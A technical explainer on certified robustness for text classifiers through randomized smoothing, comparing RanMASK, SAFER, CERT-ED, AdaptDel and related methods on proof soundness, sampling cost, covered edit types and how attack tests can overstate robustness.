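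RobustMask's printed theorem has a more basic error. It multiplies the bound by 1/C(*h*, *k*), the probability of drawing one particular mask, although the proof already sums over all the masks. For a 40-word document with 4 words visible, this divides the bound by 91,390, and the theorem then implies that changing five words can raise the score by at most 0.000005. This is false for a ranking model that gives a copy a score of 1 if it shows a certain word and 0 otherwise. If the document lacks that word, replacing one word with it raises the average score from 0 to 0.1, because one copy in ten shows it. Liu and colleagues report certifying more than 20% of the top ten candidates against changes to up to 30% of their content, but their printed certification algorithm uses the same faulty bound, so the proof does not support that figure.

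## How many copies the guarantee needs and what they cost

The proof assumes that the defender knows exactly what share of the possible masked copies get the right label. For a short text, the defender can classify them all. The 40-word news item with 4 visible words has 91,390 copies, which an A100 graphics processor would classify in a little over a minute at the speed that Huang and colleagues measured on AG News. An 80-word text with 8 visible words has 29 billion copies, which would take almost nine months at the same speed. Zeng and colleagues illustrate how large the number can get with a 20-word text and five masked words, but their figure of 1,860,480 copies counts every set of five words 120 times, once for each order. The correct number is 15,504.

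For longer texts, the defender therefore has to estimate the share from a random sample. RanMASK follows the sampling procedure that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter developed for images in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019).

### From a vote count to a lower bound

A sample can overstate the share of copies that the base classifier labels correctly. If the true share is 83%, sixteen random copies will still all get the right label about 5% of the time. A defender who set *p* to 1 from that unanimous vote would certify the 40-word item against six changes, but a share of 83% supports only three.

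To allow for such luck, the defender replaces the observed share with a Clopper-Pearson lower bound. The program draws each mask independently, so the number of right votes follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in tosses of a biased coin. If *m* of *n* copies are right, the lower bound is the share at which *m* or more right votes would occur with probability exactly *α*, the defender's chosen error rate. At any lower share, that many right votes would be even less likely. If all *n* votes are right, the bound is the *n*-th root of *α*.

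At *α* = 0.05, the bound for a unanimous vote is 0.829 with 16 copies, 0.970 with 100 and 0.9994 with 5,000. The defender puts this number in place of *p* in the condition *p* − Δ > 0.5. For the 40-word item, 16 copies certify three changed words, 100 certify five and 5,000 certify six. The smallest samples that are enough for each radius, if every vote is right, are:

| Changed words | Bound must exceed | Copies at 95% confidence | Copies at 99.9% confidence |
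|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.600 | 6 | 14 |
| 2 | 0.692 | 9 | 19 |
| 3 | 0.777 | 12 | 28 |
| 4 | 0.855 | 20 | 45 |
| 5 | 0.927 | 40 | 92 |
| 6 | 0.993 | 401 | 924 |

Certifying the sixth word takes ten times as many copies as certifying the fifth. Raising the confidence from 95% to 99.9% makes errors fifty times rarer but takes only about 2.3 times as many copies, because the number grows with the logarithm of 1/*α*. Researchers working with images usually set *α* to 0.001 and draw 100,000 copies per image, according to *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024).

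Split votes need larger samples. If 90% of the sampled copies are right, the results for the same item at 95% confidence are:

| Right votes | Lower bound | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 18 of 20 | 0.717 | 2 |
| 90 of 100 | 0.836 | 3 |
| 900 of 1,000 | 0.883 | 4 |
| 4,500 of 5,000 | 0.893 | 4 |

More copies would not help beyond this point, because even the exact share would give the same radius. Sampling needs the most copies when the share is close to a threshold, such as the 92.7% needed for five changes. If 94% of the sampled votes are right, about 1,200 copies are enough to show that the share is above this threshold, but at 93% it takes more than 20,000. The number of copies needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the distance to the threshold.

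### What 95% confidence covers

With *α* = 0.05, the lower bound for a given text exceeds the true share in at most 5% of runs. This randomness comes from the choice of masks, not from the attacker. Every attack within the certified radius fails if the bound is correct, but a bound that is too high may make the radius too large, and an attack that exploits this could work every time.

*Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (2021) uses the usual phrasing, that a radius the program returns is valid with probability 1 − *α*. Strictly, *α*, here 5%, is a share of all runs, including those that end without a certificate. If 1,000 texts all had true shares just below the threshold for one changed word, about 50 would get a certificate by luck, and all 50 certificates would be wrong.

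Huang and colleagues certified each of 7,600 AG News items at 95% confidence, so on average up to 380 of the bounds could be too high, and certified accuracy could be overstated by up to five percentage points. Cohen and colleagues call their figures "approximate" certified accuracy. The real error is probably much smaller, because a bound that is slightly too high only affects certified accuracy if it crosses a threshold. With 5,000 copies, a text whose true share is one percentage point below a threshold will wrongly pass it in at most about one run in a thousand.

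A defender who wants every certificate in a set to hold at once needs a stricter error rate for each text. *Localized Randomized Smoothing for Collective Robustness Certification* (2022) treats certifying many predictions at once as a separate statistical issue. The simplest solution is to divide *α* by the number of texts. For 1,000 texts, the error rate is 0.00005 each, and a unanimous vote of 5,000 copies still certifies six words in the 40-word example.

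Even with a certificate, a user may not receive the certified label. The certificate guarantees which label would win over all possible masks, but a deployed program uses a fresh sample of masks for each vote. Six changes could cut a unanimous share to 50.7%, and with only two labels, a vote of 1,000 copies would then return the wrong one about three times in ten. Cohen and colleagues have the program abstain when the top two counts are too close, which limits the chance of returning a wrong label to *α*. With two labels, 1,000 copies and *α* = 0.05, the winner needs at least 532 votes. RanMASK's published procedure has no such test and always returns the label with the most votes.

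### What researchers run in practice

RanMASK uses 1,000 copies to choose a label and then 5,000 new ones to bound its share. The second sample has to be new because the winning label has often been somewhat lucky in the first vote, so a bound from the same copies could be too high. In their experiments, Zeng and colleagues gave the certification program the correct label, and the program stopped if a different label won the first vote. A deployed program would not have the correct label, so it would have to certify whichever label won.

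In attack tests, Zeng and colleagues used only 100 copies per prediction, to save time. Huang and colleagues did the same, after certifying with 1,000 and 4,000. The attacked classifier therefore took less computation than the certified one, but its predictions were less stable. If the right label gets 55% of the votes on average against a single rival, it loses a vote of 100 copies about 13% of the time, and a vote of 1,000 less than 0.1% of the time. The effect on robust accuracy is unclear. Chance errors can be counted as successful attacks, but they also add noise to the scores that guide the attack's search.

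### Measured costs

Huang and colleagues give the most detailed timings for RanMASK, using the smaller version of RoBERTa as the base classifier and a masking rate of 90%. SatNews, a dataset for detecting unreliable news, has the longest texts, with an average of 385 words. The prediction times in the table are estimates, each calculated as a fifth of the time for all 5,000 copies.

| Job | Work per text | Time on one A100 |
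|---|---|---|
| Training | one masked copy in each pass over the data | 13.9 hours for all of AG News |
| Prediction | 1,000 copies | about 0.8 s (AG News), 3.6 s (SatNews) |
| Prediction and certification | 5,000 copies | 4.0 s (AG News), 17.8 s (SatNews) |
| TextFooler attack | 100 copies for every query | 302 s (IMDB) |

Training adds little to the computing time. An undefended classifier took 9.3 hours to train on AG News, and the masked version took longer mainly because it needed more passes over the data. Training across all methods and datasets took about 70 GPU-hours in total.

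Prediction time matters most to anyone who deploys the defence, because every incoming text needs a prediction. At 3.6 seconds each, a million texts a day of SatNews length would keep 41 A100s busy around the clock. A classifier that ran once per text, at the same speed per pass, would need about one GPU-hour a day.

Certification, which proves robustness against every attack, took about 250 GPU-hours across five datasets. Testing five attacks took about 200 GPU-days, or 19 times as long, because an attack needs a new prediction for every wording it tries. In the benchmark by Li and colleagues, TextFooler made an average of 317 queries per AG News item against an undefended BERT. That many queries would require 31,700 runs of the base classifier at 100 copies per query, or 317,000 at 1,000 copies, compared with 5,000 for a certificate. On IMDB, a TextFooler attack took 302 seconds per review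 on RanMASK and 12 seconds on the undefended classifier, even with a ten-minute limit on each attack.

The copies of a text do not depend on each other, so a defender can process them in parallel. This shortens the wait but does not reduce the total computation. An attack on one text is harder to speed up because each change depends on the answers to earlier queries, although several texts can be attacked at the same time. Training, attack tests and certification of a test set happen before anyone uses the classifier. A service can certify an incoming text only after it arrives, but it can skip this step if it only needs labels.

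### Drawing fewer copies

The simplest way to reduce computation is to choose a smaller sample in advance. The certificate remains valid because the Clopper-Pearson bound accounts for the sample size, but the radius may be smaller. For the 40-word item, a unanimous vote certifies five words with 40 copies and six with 5,000.

For short texts, the defender can classify every possible copy instead of sampling. At 90% masking, a 20-word text has only 190 possible copies, and any text of up to 32 words has fewer than 5,000. Classifying each of them once takes less computation than RanMASK's usual sample and gives the exact share, so the certificate no longer has an error rate. The shortest quarter of AG News items average 27 words, so this would help with a good part of that dataset. For the 40-word item, the defender could instead save the result for each sampled copy and reuse it when the same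 mask comes up again. This is also valid, but only about 130 of 5,000 random copies would be repeats, so it would save under 3% of the classifications.

With an ordinary Clopper-Pearson bound, the guarantee breaks if the defender stops sampling as soon as the votes look good enough. Every check gives a lucky run another chance to pass, and someone who keeps checking for long enough will eventually certify a radius that is too large. The defender also can't just draw more copies and test again when 5,000 turn out to be too few, because, as Voráček points out, the first test has already used up the permitted error.

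*Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (Horváth, Müller and colleagues, 2021) solves this by planning the checks in advance. The method first tries to certify a chosen radius with a small sample. If the result is unclear, it draws a much larger one, and it stops early if success looks unlikely. In Voráček's comparison, the method used four stages, with 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 copies. Each stage has an error probability of at most *α*/4, so the total stays within *α*.

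Voráček's own method lets the defender check after every copy. It uses a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that *all* contain the true share with probability at least 1 − *α*. One way to build such a sequence is to imagine a gambler betting on each vote at odds that would be fair if the true share were, say, 0.777. In a fair game, the chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 20 is at most one in 20. If the gambler's money grows twentyfold, the defender can therefore rule out 0.777 at 95% confidence. The program runs this test for every possible share at once, and the shares not yet ruled out form the interval.

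For the 40-word item, Voráček's formula requires 21 unanimous votes to certify three words, 76 for five and 935 for six. This is about twice as many as a sample of fixed size requires, because the formula allows sampling to stop at any time. The method saves copies by not having to draw 5,000 for every text. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the betting method needed an average of 531 to 2,169 copies to decide whether an image met a chosen radius, while the staged method needed 1,976 to 4,623.

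The betting method uses only the count of right and wrong votes, so it works for masked text without any change to its proof. The lower bound is valid at every point, so the program can stop at a fixed limit and report the radius it has reached. Texts whose share of right votes is close to a threshold will still run to that limit.

### Making each copy shorter

A masked copy is as long as the original text, so the network processes hundreds of mask tokens that carry almost no information. CERT-ED avoids this by deleting words instead of masking them. With 90% of the words deleted, certification took 2.4 seconds on AG News and 5.8 seconds on SatNews, compared with 4.0 and 17.8 seconds for masking. A separate proof establishes the guarantee for deletion.

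RanMASK could probably save time in a similar way. The base classifier could discard the mask tokens before processing the rest, without changing the proof or Δ. The defender would have to retrain the base classifier and check its accuracy, but the results for deletion suggest that accuracy on long texts would fall only slightly.

*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) goes further and deletes a larger share of the words in longer texts. This needs a new proof, because an attacker who adds or removes words also changes the deletion rate. The version with tuned rates, AdaptDel+, certified an IMDB review in 1.8 seconds, compared with 3.3 for CERT-ED and 13.3 for RanMASK. Tuning took 8 to 12 GPU-hours per dataset but only has to be done once. AdaptDel+ was 1.2 points more accurate than RanMASK on IMDB but 2.8 points less accurate on LUN, another collection for detecting unreliable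 news.

Running the base classifier takes nearly all the remaining time. In AdaptDel, calculating the radius takes less than 5% of the total, so a faster formula for the certificate would save little time.

### Replacing the sample

Two methods from 2026 avoid most or all of the sampling, but so far only for images. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) replaces most of the noisy copies with a direct calculation on the label probabilities. The paper reports that this cuts the computation per image almost tenfold and preserves the formal guarantee. The guarantee covers changes to an image's pixel values up to a limit on their total size, so masked text would need a different derivation.

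In *RRISE*, Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) train a second network, called a surrogate, to predict how the base classifier would vote on noisy copies of an image. They then compare its predictions with real votes on a separate set of images to find how much to subtract from each prediction for it to be a safe lower bound. One run of the surrogate replaces 10,000 runs of the base classifier, and certified accuracy stays within 0.84 percentage points of the sampled version.

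Preparing the surrogate takes a lot of computation, so it reduces the total only after 50,000 to 100,000 images. Two methods that adjust the number of copies to each image used averages of 5,883 and 7,281 copies on CIFAR-10 instead of 10,000, and the surrogate needs about 200,000 images to match their total computation.

The surrogate's guarantee is also weaker. The main experiments set *α* to 0.25, which gives only 75% confidence, although Park and colleagues also tested stricter levels. More importantly, the probability now depends on the inputs as well as the noise. The guarantee holds on average for new images that resemble the calibration set, and they acknowledge that it may fail if the inputs change.

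The deployed system runs the surrogate instead of taking a vote, and the surrogate is an ordinary network that an attacker may be able to fool directly. A certificate for the original image doesn't rule this out, because it shows only that the vote would survive a small alteration to the image. Drawing fresh random copies of each input avoids the problem, because the Clopper-Pearson bound is valid for any text, including text written by an attacker.

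## Which changes to a text a certificate covers

A certificate may not cover the change an attacker makes, even if its proof is sound and it is based on many copies. RanMASK's certificates cover replaced words. Some other smoothing methods cover only replacements from a list of synonyms, while others also cover inserted and deleted words, so a radius of 3 can cover different changes depending on the method.

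### Synonyms from a fixed table

Ye and colleagues assume that the attacker takes every replacement from a synonym table that the defender also has. Their method, SAFER, makes each copy of a text by replacing every word with a random pick from a set of up to 100 related words. If the attacker has swapped "good" for "great", SAFER draws from the set for "great" instead of the set for "good". If the two sets share 95 of their 100 words, the swap can affect at most 5% of the copies. The overlaps multiply across swaps, so two such swaps can affect at most 9.75%. The top label is safe if its lead over the runner-up is more than twice the affected share, the same condition as in the masking proof.

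Ye and colleagues let the attacker replace every word at once. With 20 replaceable words and 95% overlap for each, 64% of the copies could change, and even a unanimous vote would not be enough. SAFER avoids this problem by building its sets from groups of linked words, which include a word's synonyms, the synonyms of those synonyms, and so on. If a group has fewer than 100 words, every word in it gets the whole group as its set, so swapping one member for another has no effect on the copies.

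The size of the sets affects both clean accuracy and the share of reviews certified. With a small convolutional network on IMDB, sets of up to 20 words gave a clean accuracy of 88.5%, but only 65.6% of reviews were certified. Raising the limit to 100 words increased the certified share to 81.2% at almost the same clean accuracy, but at 1,000 words both figures fell below 68%. With BERT, SAFER certified 87.35% of IMDB reviews. On Amazon product reviews, it certified only 24.9% with the small network, compared with 14.0% for the better of the two interval-bound methods.

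All these figures depend on the synonym table. SAFER's proof does not cover a misspelling such as "m0vie", or a BERT-Attack substitute that is missing from the table. Ye and colleagues leave such words to future work, and suggest adding an "unknown word" entry to every synonym set as a naive first step. Liu and colleagues criticise CertDR, an earlier synonym-based defence for search engines, for the same limitation, since a defender is unlikely to know which word list the attacker will use.

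### Why one extra word breaks the masking proof

RanMASK needs no table of allowed substitutions, because its proof allows any replacement. Zeng and colleagues limit the attacker by Hamming distance, the number of positions at which two texts of equal length have different words. Their certificate therefore covers an inserted character, which only misspells a word, but not an inserted or deleted word. Padding both texts to a common length doesn't help much, because a word added at the front moves every later word along by one place, and the texts may then differ at every position.

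The proof relies on the two texts having identical copies. At 90% masking, every copy of a 40-word text has 4 words and 36 mask tokens. If the attacker adds a word, every copy has 4 words and 37 mask tokens, so none matches a copy of the original. In the worst case, the base classifier could change its label on all the new copies. Huang and colleagues therefore object in *CERT-ED* that a single inserted word voids any substitution certificate, and point out that published attack programs already insert words. RanMASK offers no proof that the classifier will resist such an insertion, although it may well do so.

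### Deleting words to certify any edit

CERT-ED measures changes to a text by Levenshtein distance, or edit distance, which is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one text into another. To make a copy, the program deletes each word independently with a fixed probability and joins up the rest. "I really like the movie" and "I like the movie" can both be reduced to "like movie", which doesn't show how long the original was. The proof relies on the fact that texts of different lengths can produce identical copies.

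Let *ρ* be the deletion rate, *p* a lower bound on the top label's share of the votes, and *q* an upper bound on the runner-up's share. If the attacker has replaced *r* words, a copy loses all of them with probability *ρ*^*r*, so at most 1 − *ρ*^*r* of the votes can change. The label is safe if *p* − *q* is greater than 2(1 − *ρ*^*r*). Solving for *r* gives the certified radius:

*r* = log(1 − (*p* − *q*)/2) / log *ρ*, rounded down.

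Huang and colleagues prove that replacing words is the attacker's best use of a given number of edits. A radius certified for substitutions therefore also holds for any mixture of insertions, deletions and substitutions.

With 90% deletion and a vote of 90% to 10%, the formula gives log 0.6 / log 0.9 = 4.85, so the radius is 4. A unanimous vote gives a radius of 6. Masking gave the same two radii for the 40-word news item, but those radii covered only substitutions.

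If the attacker can only have added words, the radius for the same 90% to 10% vote rises to 15. About 20.6% of the copies contain none of 15 added words, so they are also valid copies of the original text. Only 10% of all votes went against the winning label, so at least 10.6 of those 20.6 percentage points went to it. That is more than half, so the original text gets the same label.

The table shows which changes to "I really like the movie" each method would cover if SAFER had certified the sentence and the other two methods had a radius of 2.

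| Change | SAFER | RanMASK | CERT-ED |
|---|---|---|---|
| "really" becomes "truly" | if the table lists it | yes | yes |
| "movie" becomes "m0vie" | no | yes | yes |
| "honestly" added at the start | no | no | yes |
| "really", "like" and "movie" all become listed synonyms | yes | no | no |

### How CERT-ED compares with RanMASK

These are the main results from the tests by Huang and colleagues, with the share of words that each method hides or deletes:

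| Dataset | Average words | Share removed | RanMASK: accuracy, median radius | CERT-ED: accuracy, median radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 38 | 80% | 93.9%, 2 | 93.3%, 2 |
| IMDB | 231 | 90% | 86.9%, 2 | 88.3%, 2 |
| Emails | 228 | 90% | 97.7%, 6 | 97.8%, 6 |
| LUN | 270 | 90% | 97.9%, 6 | 98.3%, 6 |
| SatNews | 385 | 95% | 90.1%, 7 | 92.1%, 8 |

CERT-ED is more accurate on four of the five datasets, but the difference on the emails is only about four messages out of 2,378. The result also depends on the rate. At 80%, RanMASK was slightly more accurate on both IMDB and the emails. The stronger argument for CERT-ED is that it covers more kinds of change at about the same accuracy and radius.

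CERT-ED does worse than RanMASK on short texts. On AG News, with 90% of words masked, RanMASK had a clean accuracy of 92.4% and a median radius of 4, against 91.7% and 3 for CERT-ED at 90% deletion. Huang and colleagues suggest that masking has an advantage here because it preserves text length and word positions. Another likely cause is that the number of words CERT-ED keeps varies from copy to copy. The shortest quarter of AG News items average 27 words, and at 90% deletion about 6% of the copies of such an item are empty. The base classifier has to give all empty copies the same label, whatever the news was about. At 231 words, empty copies practically never occur.

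### Counting the texts inside a guarantee

A radius of 3 edits and a radius of 4 substitutions are hard to rank, because each covers texts that the other does not. Huang and colleagues therefore also report the certified cardinality, the number of different texts that the certificate covers. For a 38-word text and RoBERTa's vocabulary, a radius of 1 covers about 1.9 million texts if only substitutions count, and about 3.9 million if insertions and deletions count too. Nearly all the extra texts come from insertions, since there are only 38 ways to delete a word.

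Adding one word to the radius increases the number of texts a certificate covers far more than adding new kinds of edit does. On AG News, at a radius of 2, RanMASK's median certificate covers about 1.8 trillion texts and CERT-ED's covers at least 4.5 trillion. At 90%, where RanMASK's median radius is one word larger, its certificate covers thousands of times more texts than CERT-ED's. On SatNews at 95%, CERT-ED has the larger radius and covers tens of millions of times more texts. The figures for CERT-ED are lower bounds, typically about ten times too low, because an exact count takes too much computation.

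Counting the texts each certificate covers allows their sizes to be compared, but it gives every text equal weight, and most of these texts are gibberish that no attacker would send. The count can also favour a narrow threat model. Under the synonym lists of Jia and colleagues, a typical IMDB review has 10³¹ variants, while RanMASK's median certificate at 90% masking covers about 10¹⁴ texts. A certificate for all the listed synonyms would therefore be about 10¹⁷ times larger, but it wouldn't cover misspellings.

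### A deletion rate that grows with length

A fixed deletion rate removes the same share of words from a 50-word review as from a 500-word review, although the longer one usually has more words than the classifier needs. In *AdaptDel*, Huang and colleagues set a minimum rate and use higher rates for texts longer than average, so that the expected number of remaining words stays about the same. With a 90% minimum on IMDB, the method keeps about 23 words of any review longer than average, so it deletes 95% of a 460-word review.

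Because an inserted word can now change the deletion rate, a copy with none of the attacker's words can come from either version of the text, but with different probabilities. The program calculates how much the probability changes for each number of remaining words. It then takes the worst case, in which the correct votes come from the copies whose probability falls most. It repeats the calculation for every combination of insertions, deletions and substitutions that adds up to *r* edits.

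AdaptDel+ sorts texts into groups by length and searches for the best number of words to keep in each group. On most datasets, it picks the number that gives the largest radius at which it can still certify 75% of the texts.

Huang and colleagues report that the two methods increase the mean certified radius by more than 50% on average, and the median cardinality by up to 30 orders of magnitude. However, they compare them with CERT-ED at 90% deletion, and CERT-ED itself gains a lot from a higher rate:

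| Method | IMDB: accuracy, median cardinality | Emails: accuracy, median cardinality | LUN: accuracy, median cardinality |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERT-ED, 90% | 88.3%, 10^14.5 | 97.8%, 10^38.7 | 98.3%, 10^37.9 |
| CERT-ED, 95% | 85.6%, 10^21.2 | 97.8%, 10^67.0 | 96.1%, 10^61.4 |
| AdaptDel, at least 95% | 85.3%, 10^20.9 | 97.7%, 10^69.8 | 96.2%, 10^65.7 |
| AdaptDel+ | 88.1%, 10^14.0 | 96.9%, 10^72.7 | 95.1%, 10^66.9 |

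Most of the 30 orders of magnitude therefore come from deleting more words, which a defender can also do with CERT-ED. Adapting the deletion rate to text length adds another three or four orders of magnitude on the emails and LUN, and none on IMDB. The method should help most where lengths vary widely, and on IMDB and Yelp (customer reviews), the gains were clearest among the longest quarter of texts.

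### The dispute over Text-CRS

Zhang, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Text-CRS*, had already claimed certificates for synonym substitution, reordering, insertion and deletion. For substitution, their method picks close synonyms more often than distant ones, and it certified more texts than SAFER in 17 of 18 comparisons. Across all four operations, their best settings certified 90.2% of texts on average, while undefended models had an average clean accuracy of 91.2%. The 90.2% includes any text with a certificate, however few edits the certificate covers.

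Huang and colleagues left Text-CRS out of their experiments in *CERT-ED* because, they argue, its guarantee is empty when measured in edits. Text-CRS puts a text into a fixed number of slots, *n*, and represents each word as a list of numbers. To delete a word, it blanks the word's slot and moves the blank to the end. The certificate limits both the number of blanked words and the total number of places the slots move. Even with a unanimous vote, the limit on movement is at most *n*.

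Suppose a ten-word text fills all ten slots and the attacker deletes the first word. The blank moves nine places and the other nine words move one place each, for a total of 18. For a text of *n* words that fills *n* slots, the total is 2(*n* − 1), which is greater than *n* when *n* is more than 2. Deleting the last word moves nothing, so Text-CRS can cover some deletions. But an edit-distance certificate must hold wherever the attacker deletes a word, so the edit-distance radius is 0.

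The argument is correct for a text that fills every slot, but many texts are shorter. Deleting the first word of a 40-word text in 256 slots takes only 78 places of movement, because the blank can stop where the padding begins. The limit on movement also looks stricter than necessary. For its deletion certificate, Text-CRS shuffles the whole text at random in every copy, so the original word order cannot affect the vote, and a better theorem would not need to limit movement at all. The objection therefore shows a weakness in the published formula for deletions, but the method itself may be able to certify more.

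The insertion certificate is also limited to insertions that keep the total change in the numbers representing the words within a set amount. Huang and colleagues calculate that, in a full text, inserting one word can change these numbers by more than the largest amount Zhang and colleagues certified, so the certificate doesn't cover every insertion.

### Masking for search rankings

RobustMask's certificate is meant to keep lower-ranked documents out of the top *K* results after an attacker replaces up to a given number of their words. The program compares the documents ranked *K* and *K* + 1, and certifies the ranking if the gap between their average scores over masked copies is larger than any rise in score the attacker could cause. The attacker may use any replacement words, whereas CertDR allowed only listed synonyms.

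Liu and colleagues report 58% on a measure of certified top-ten rankings, compared with 9.5% for CertDR, but the error in their printed theorem undermines this comparison. Their test passages average 58 words, so changing 30% of the content means replacing about 17 words. If each masked copy leaves six words unmasked, roughly 89% of the copies contain at least one visible replacement. Scores run from 0 to 1, so without further knowledge of the ranking model, a valid certificate would need a gap of about 0.89 between the scores of two neighbouring documents. Even if each copy left only one word unmasked, the gap would need to be about 0.29.

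Liu and colleagues' results against attacks don't depend on the theorem. The success rate of PRADA, a word-substitution attack on rankings, fell from 57.4% to 16.7%, while the usual measures of ranking quality dropped by only 1% to 2%. They also report good results against keyword stuffing, but stuffing normally adds words to a page, and their certificate, like RanMASK's, applies only if the new words overwrite old ones.

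### Edits and meaning

Defenders care about whether a change of wording preserves the meaning, and every threat model here is a proxy for that. In *AdaptDel*, Huang and colleagues call edit distance a "syntactic surrogate" for it. Five changes are enough to reverse the meaning of most sentences, and often one is enough. For example, "I loved every minute" and "I hated every minute" are one edit apart. If a classifier labels both correctly, neither can have a certified radius of 1, because a single edit changes the correct label.

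Small radii on film reviews are partly a consequence of the task. With 99% of the words deleted, CERT-ED reached a median radius of 25 edits on the emails, with 84.2% accuracy, but only 6 on IMDB. Six well-chosen edits can make many favourable reviews unfavourable, and the certificate then guarantees that the classifier will keep the original label, which is now wrong.

Attack programs are designed to preserve meaning, but they don't always do so. Zhang and colleagues asked a 2023 version of ChatGPT whether altered texts that had fooled a classifier still meant the same as the originals. The answer was yes for 73% on average, and for only 58% of TextFooler's alterations to AG News. Answers from such an early chatbot are a rough measure, but the label probably should change in some of the attacks that these certificates rule out.

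A paraphrase can also keep the meaning of a text and still fall outside the certificate. "I would gladly watch this film again" and "Seeing that movie once more sounds great to me" have no words in common and are nine edits apart, while the largest radius that CERT-ED can certify at 90% deletion is 6. SAFER could cover a sentence in which every word is replaced by a listed synonym, but not one with a new structure. A higher deletion rate would not solve this. To cover a complete rewrite, the radius would have to be at least the number of words in the text. The certificate would then include every other text of that length, and the classifier would have to give them all the same label.

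## What attack tests measure and how they can mislead

Zeng and colleagues report certificates against five changed words for more than half of their AG News items at 90% masking, though the correct figure is probably four. They also ran standard attacks on the classifier. Under TextFooler, the vote ensemble labelled 55.1% of the items correctly and the logit ensemble 42.7%. Under BERT-Attack, the figures were 41.1% and 30.0%. Three of these four results are below 50%, which looks odd when more than half the items reportedly have a certificate that holds against every attack.

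### Why robust accuracy can fall below certified accuracy

Certificates and attack tests allow different numbers of changes. Certified accuracy at *d* words is a lower bound on accuracy under any attack that changes at most *d* words, but a standard attack can keep changing words until the label flips. Suppose a 43-word item has a certified radius of 4 and BERT-Attack flips its label by changing seven words. The certificate is still valid because it covers at most four changes. If each masked copy leaves four words visible, about 52% of the copies show at least one of the seven changed words, so the proof no longer applies.

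If at least half the items have a certified radius of 4 and only 41.1% survive BERT-Attack, the attack must have changed five or more words in at least 9% of all items, apart from chance errors in the vote. The certificates cover only the vote, so they don't guarantee a minimum accuracy under attack for the logit ensemble.

To compare robust accuracy directly with certified accuracy, a tester would have to limit the attack to *d* words and use the vote for both measurements. Robust accuracy should then be at least as high as certified accuracy, apart from sampling error.

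### How voting stalls a score-based attack

The choice between counting votes and averaging logits can matter more to the test result than the defence itself. These are the robust accuracies that Zeng and colleagues measured on AG News with BERT as the base classifier:

| Classifier | TextFooler | BERT-Attack | DeepWordBug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended BERT | 5.6% | 16.3% | 16.6% |
| RanMASK at 5%, logits | 13.2% | 25.6% | 23.4% |
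| RanMASK at 5%, votes | 68.6% | 63.0% | 77.1% |
| RanMASK at 90%, logits | 47.3% | 38.3% | 39.6% |
| RanMASK at 90%, votes | 51.9% | 46.3% | 51.8% |
| SAFER, logits | 26.1% | 29.0% | 31.9% |
| SAFER, votes | 78.6% | 63.4% | 78.4% |

At 5% masking, RanMASK hides two words of a 43-word text, so a changed word stays visible in 95% of the masked copies, and voting cannot certify robustness to even one change. Masking 90% of the words can certify robustness to several changes, but when both settings use voting, 5% masking scores higher under all three attacks.

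A score-based attack relies on changes in the score. A vote ensemble's score for a label is that label's share of the votes. When few words are hidden, the copies are nearly identical and tend to get the same label. Suppose the base classifier scores "sport" 5 points above "business" on every copy of a sports item, and three word substitutions would each reduce this lead by 2 points.

| Words changed | Lead of "sport" on each copy | Votes for "sport" |
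|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 100 of 100 |
| 1 | 3 | 100 of 100 |
| 2 | 1 | 100 of 100 |
| 3 | −1 | 0 of 100 |

With averaged logits, the score drops after every substitution, so the attack continues to the third. With votes, the first substitution appears to have no effect. As Li and colleagues point out, all the words then look equally unimportant, and the attack skips any word for which no synonym lowers the score. Both ensembles misclassify the text with three changes, but the attack on the vote ensemble never finds it.

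At 90% masking, each copy keeps a different small set of words, and the votes are usually split. Changing one word affects about a tenth of the copies, and some of them switch labels, so the vote counts give the attack a rough signal. This explains why votes and logits give much closer results at that rate.

Zeng and colleagues support this explanation with measurements of entropy. Entropy is zero when a classifier puts its whole prediction on one label, and it rises as the prediction spreads more evenly across labels. At the start of TextFooler's attack on 1,000 AG News items, the average entropy was 0.006 for SAFER. For RanMASK it was 0.025 at 5% masking, 0.036 at 10%, 0.102 at 50% and 0.587 at 90%. A vote of 99 to 1 has an entropy of about 0.06, so SAFER's copies probably agreed completely on about nine items in ten.

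A defender who relied on vote results could choose the wrong masking rate. When the defence used votes, robust accuracy on AG News fell steeply as the masking rate rose from 5% to 30%, then rose again as masking increased to 90%. When it used logits, robust accuracy generally rose with the masking rate and was highest at 90% masking.

Which defence does better also depends on whether both use votes or logits. Under TextFooler, SAFER beats RanMASK at 90% masking by 27 points with votes but loses by 21 with logits. SAFER also had an advantage in this test because it used the same synonym table as TextFooler. Zeng and colleagues expect SAFER's robust accuracy to drop sharply under an attack that changes several words at a time, because such an attack wouldn't need each single change to move the score.

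On IMDB with 30% masking, votes did better than logits only under DeepWordBug. They did worse under TextFooler (18.0% against 23.5%) and BERT-Attack (17.0% against 22.0%). The published IMDB percentages are all multiples of 0.5, which suggests a sample of 200 reviews, so gaps of about five points could be due to chance.

Zeng et al. and Li et al. both recommend averaging logits when aiming to show that a defence works. The two papers share several authors and report identical vote results under TextFooler for SAFER and for RanMASK at 5%, so those results probably come from one experiment.

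The logit test measures a different classifier from the one with the certificate, so an altered text that flips the average may not flip the vote. A tester could instead use the logits to search for adversarial texts, then check whether those texts also fool the vote.

### Overconfidence has the same effect

Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) produced a similar effect without copies or votes in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*. They divided the raw scores of an ordinary classifier for film-review sentences by a number much smaller than 1 before converting them to probabilities. This pushes the top label's probability to almost 100% but never changes which label comes first, so every text that fooled the original classifier also fools the new one. Clean accuracy stayed at 89.0%, but robust accuracy rose from 17.8% to 54.4% under TextFooler and from 20.1% to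 65.6% under DeepWordBug.

They then rescaled the classifier's scores so that its confidence matched its accuracy on ordinary texts. They attacked the rescaled version and tested the resulting texts on the overconfident one. Robust accuracy under TextFooler returned to 17.8%.

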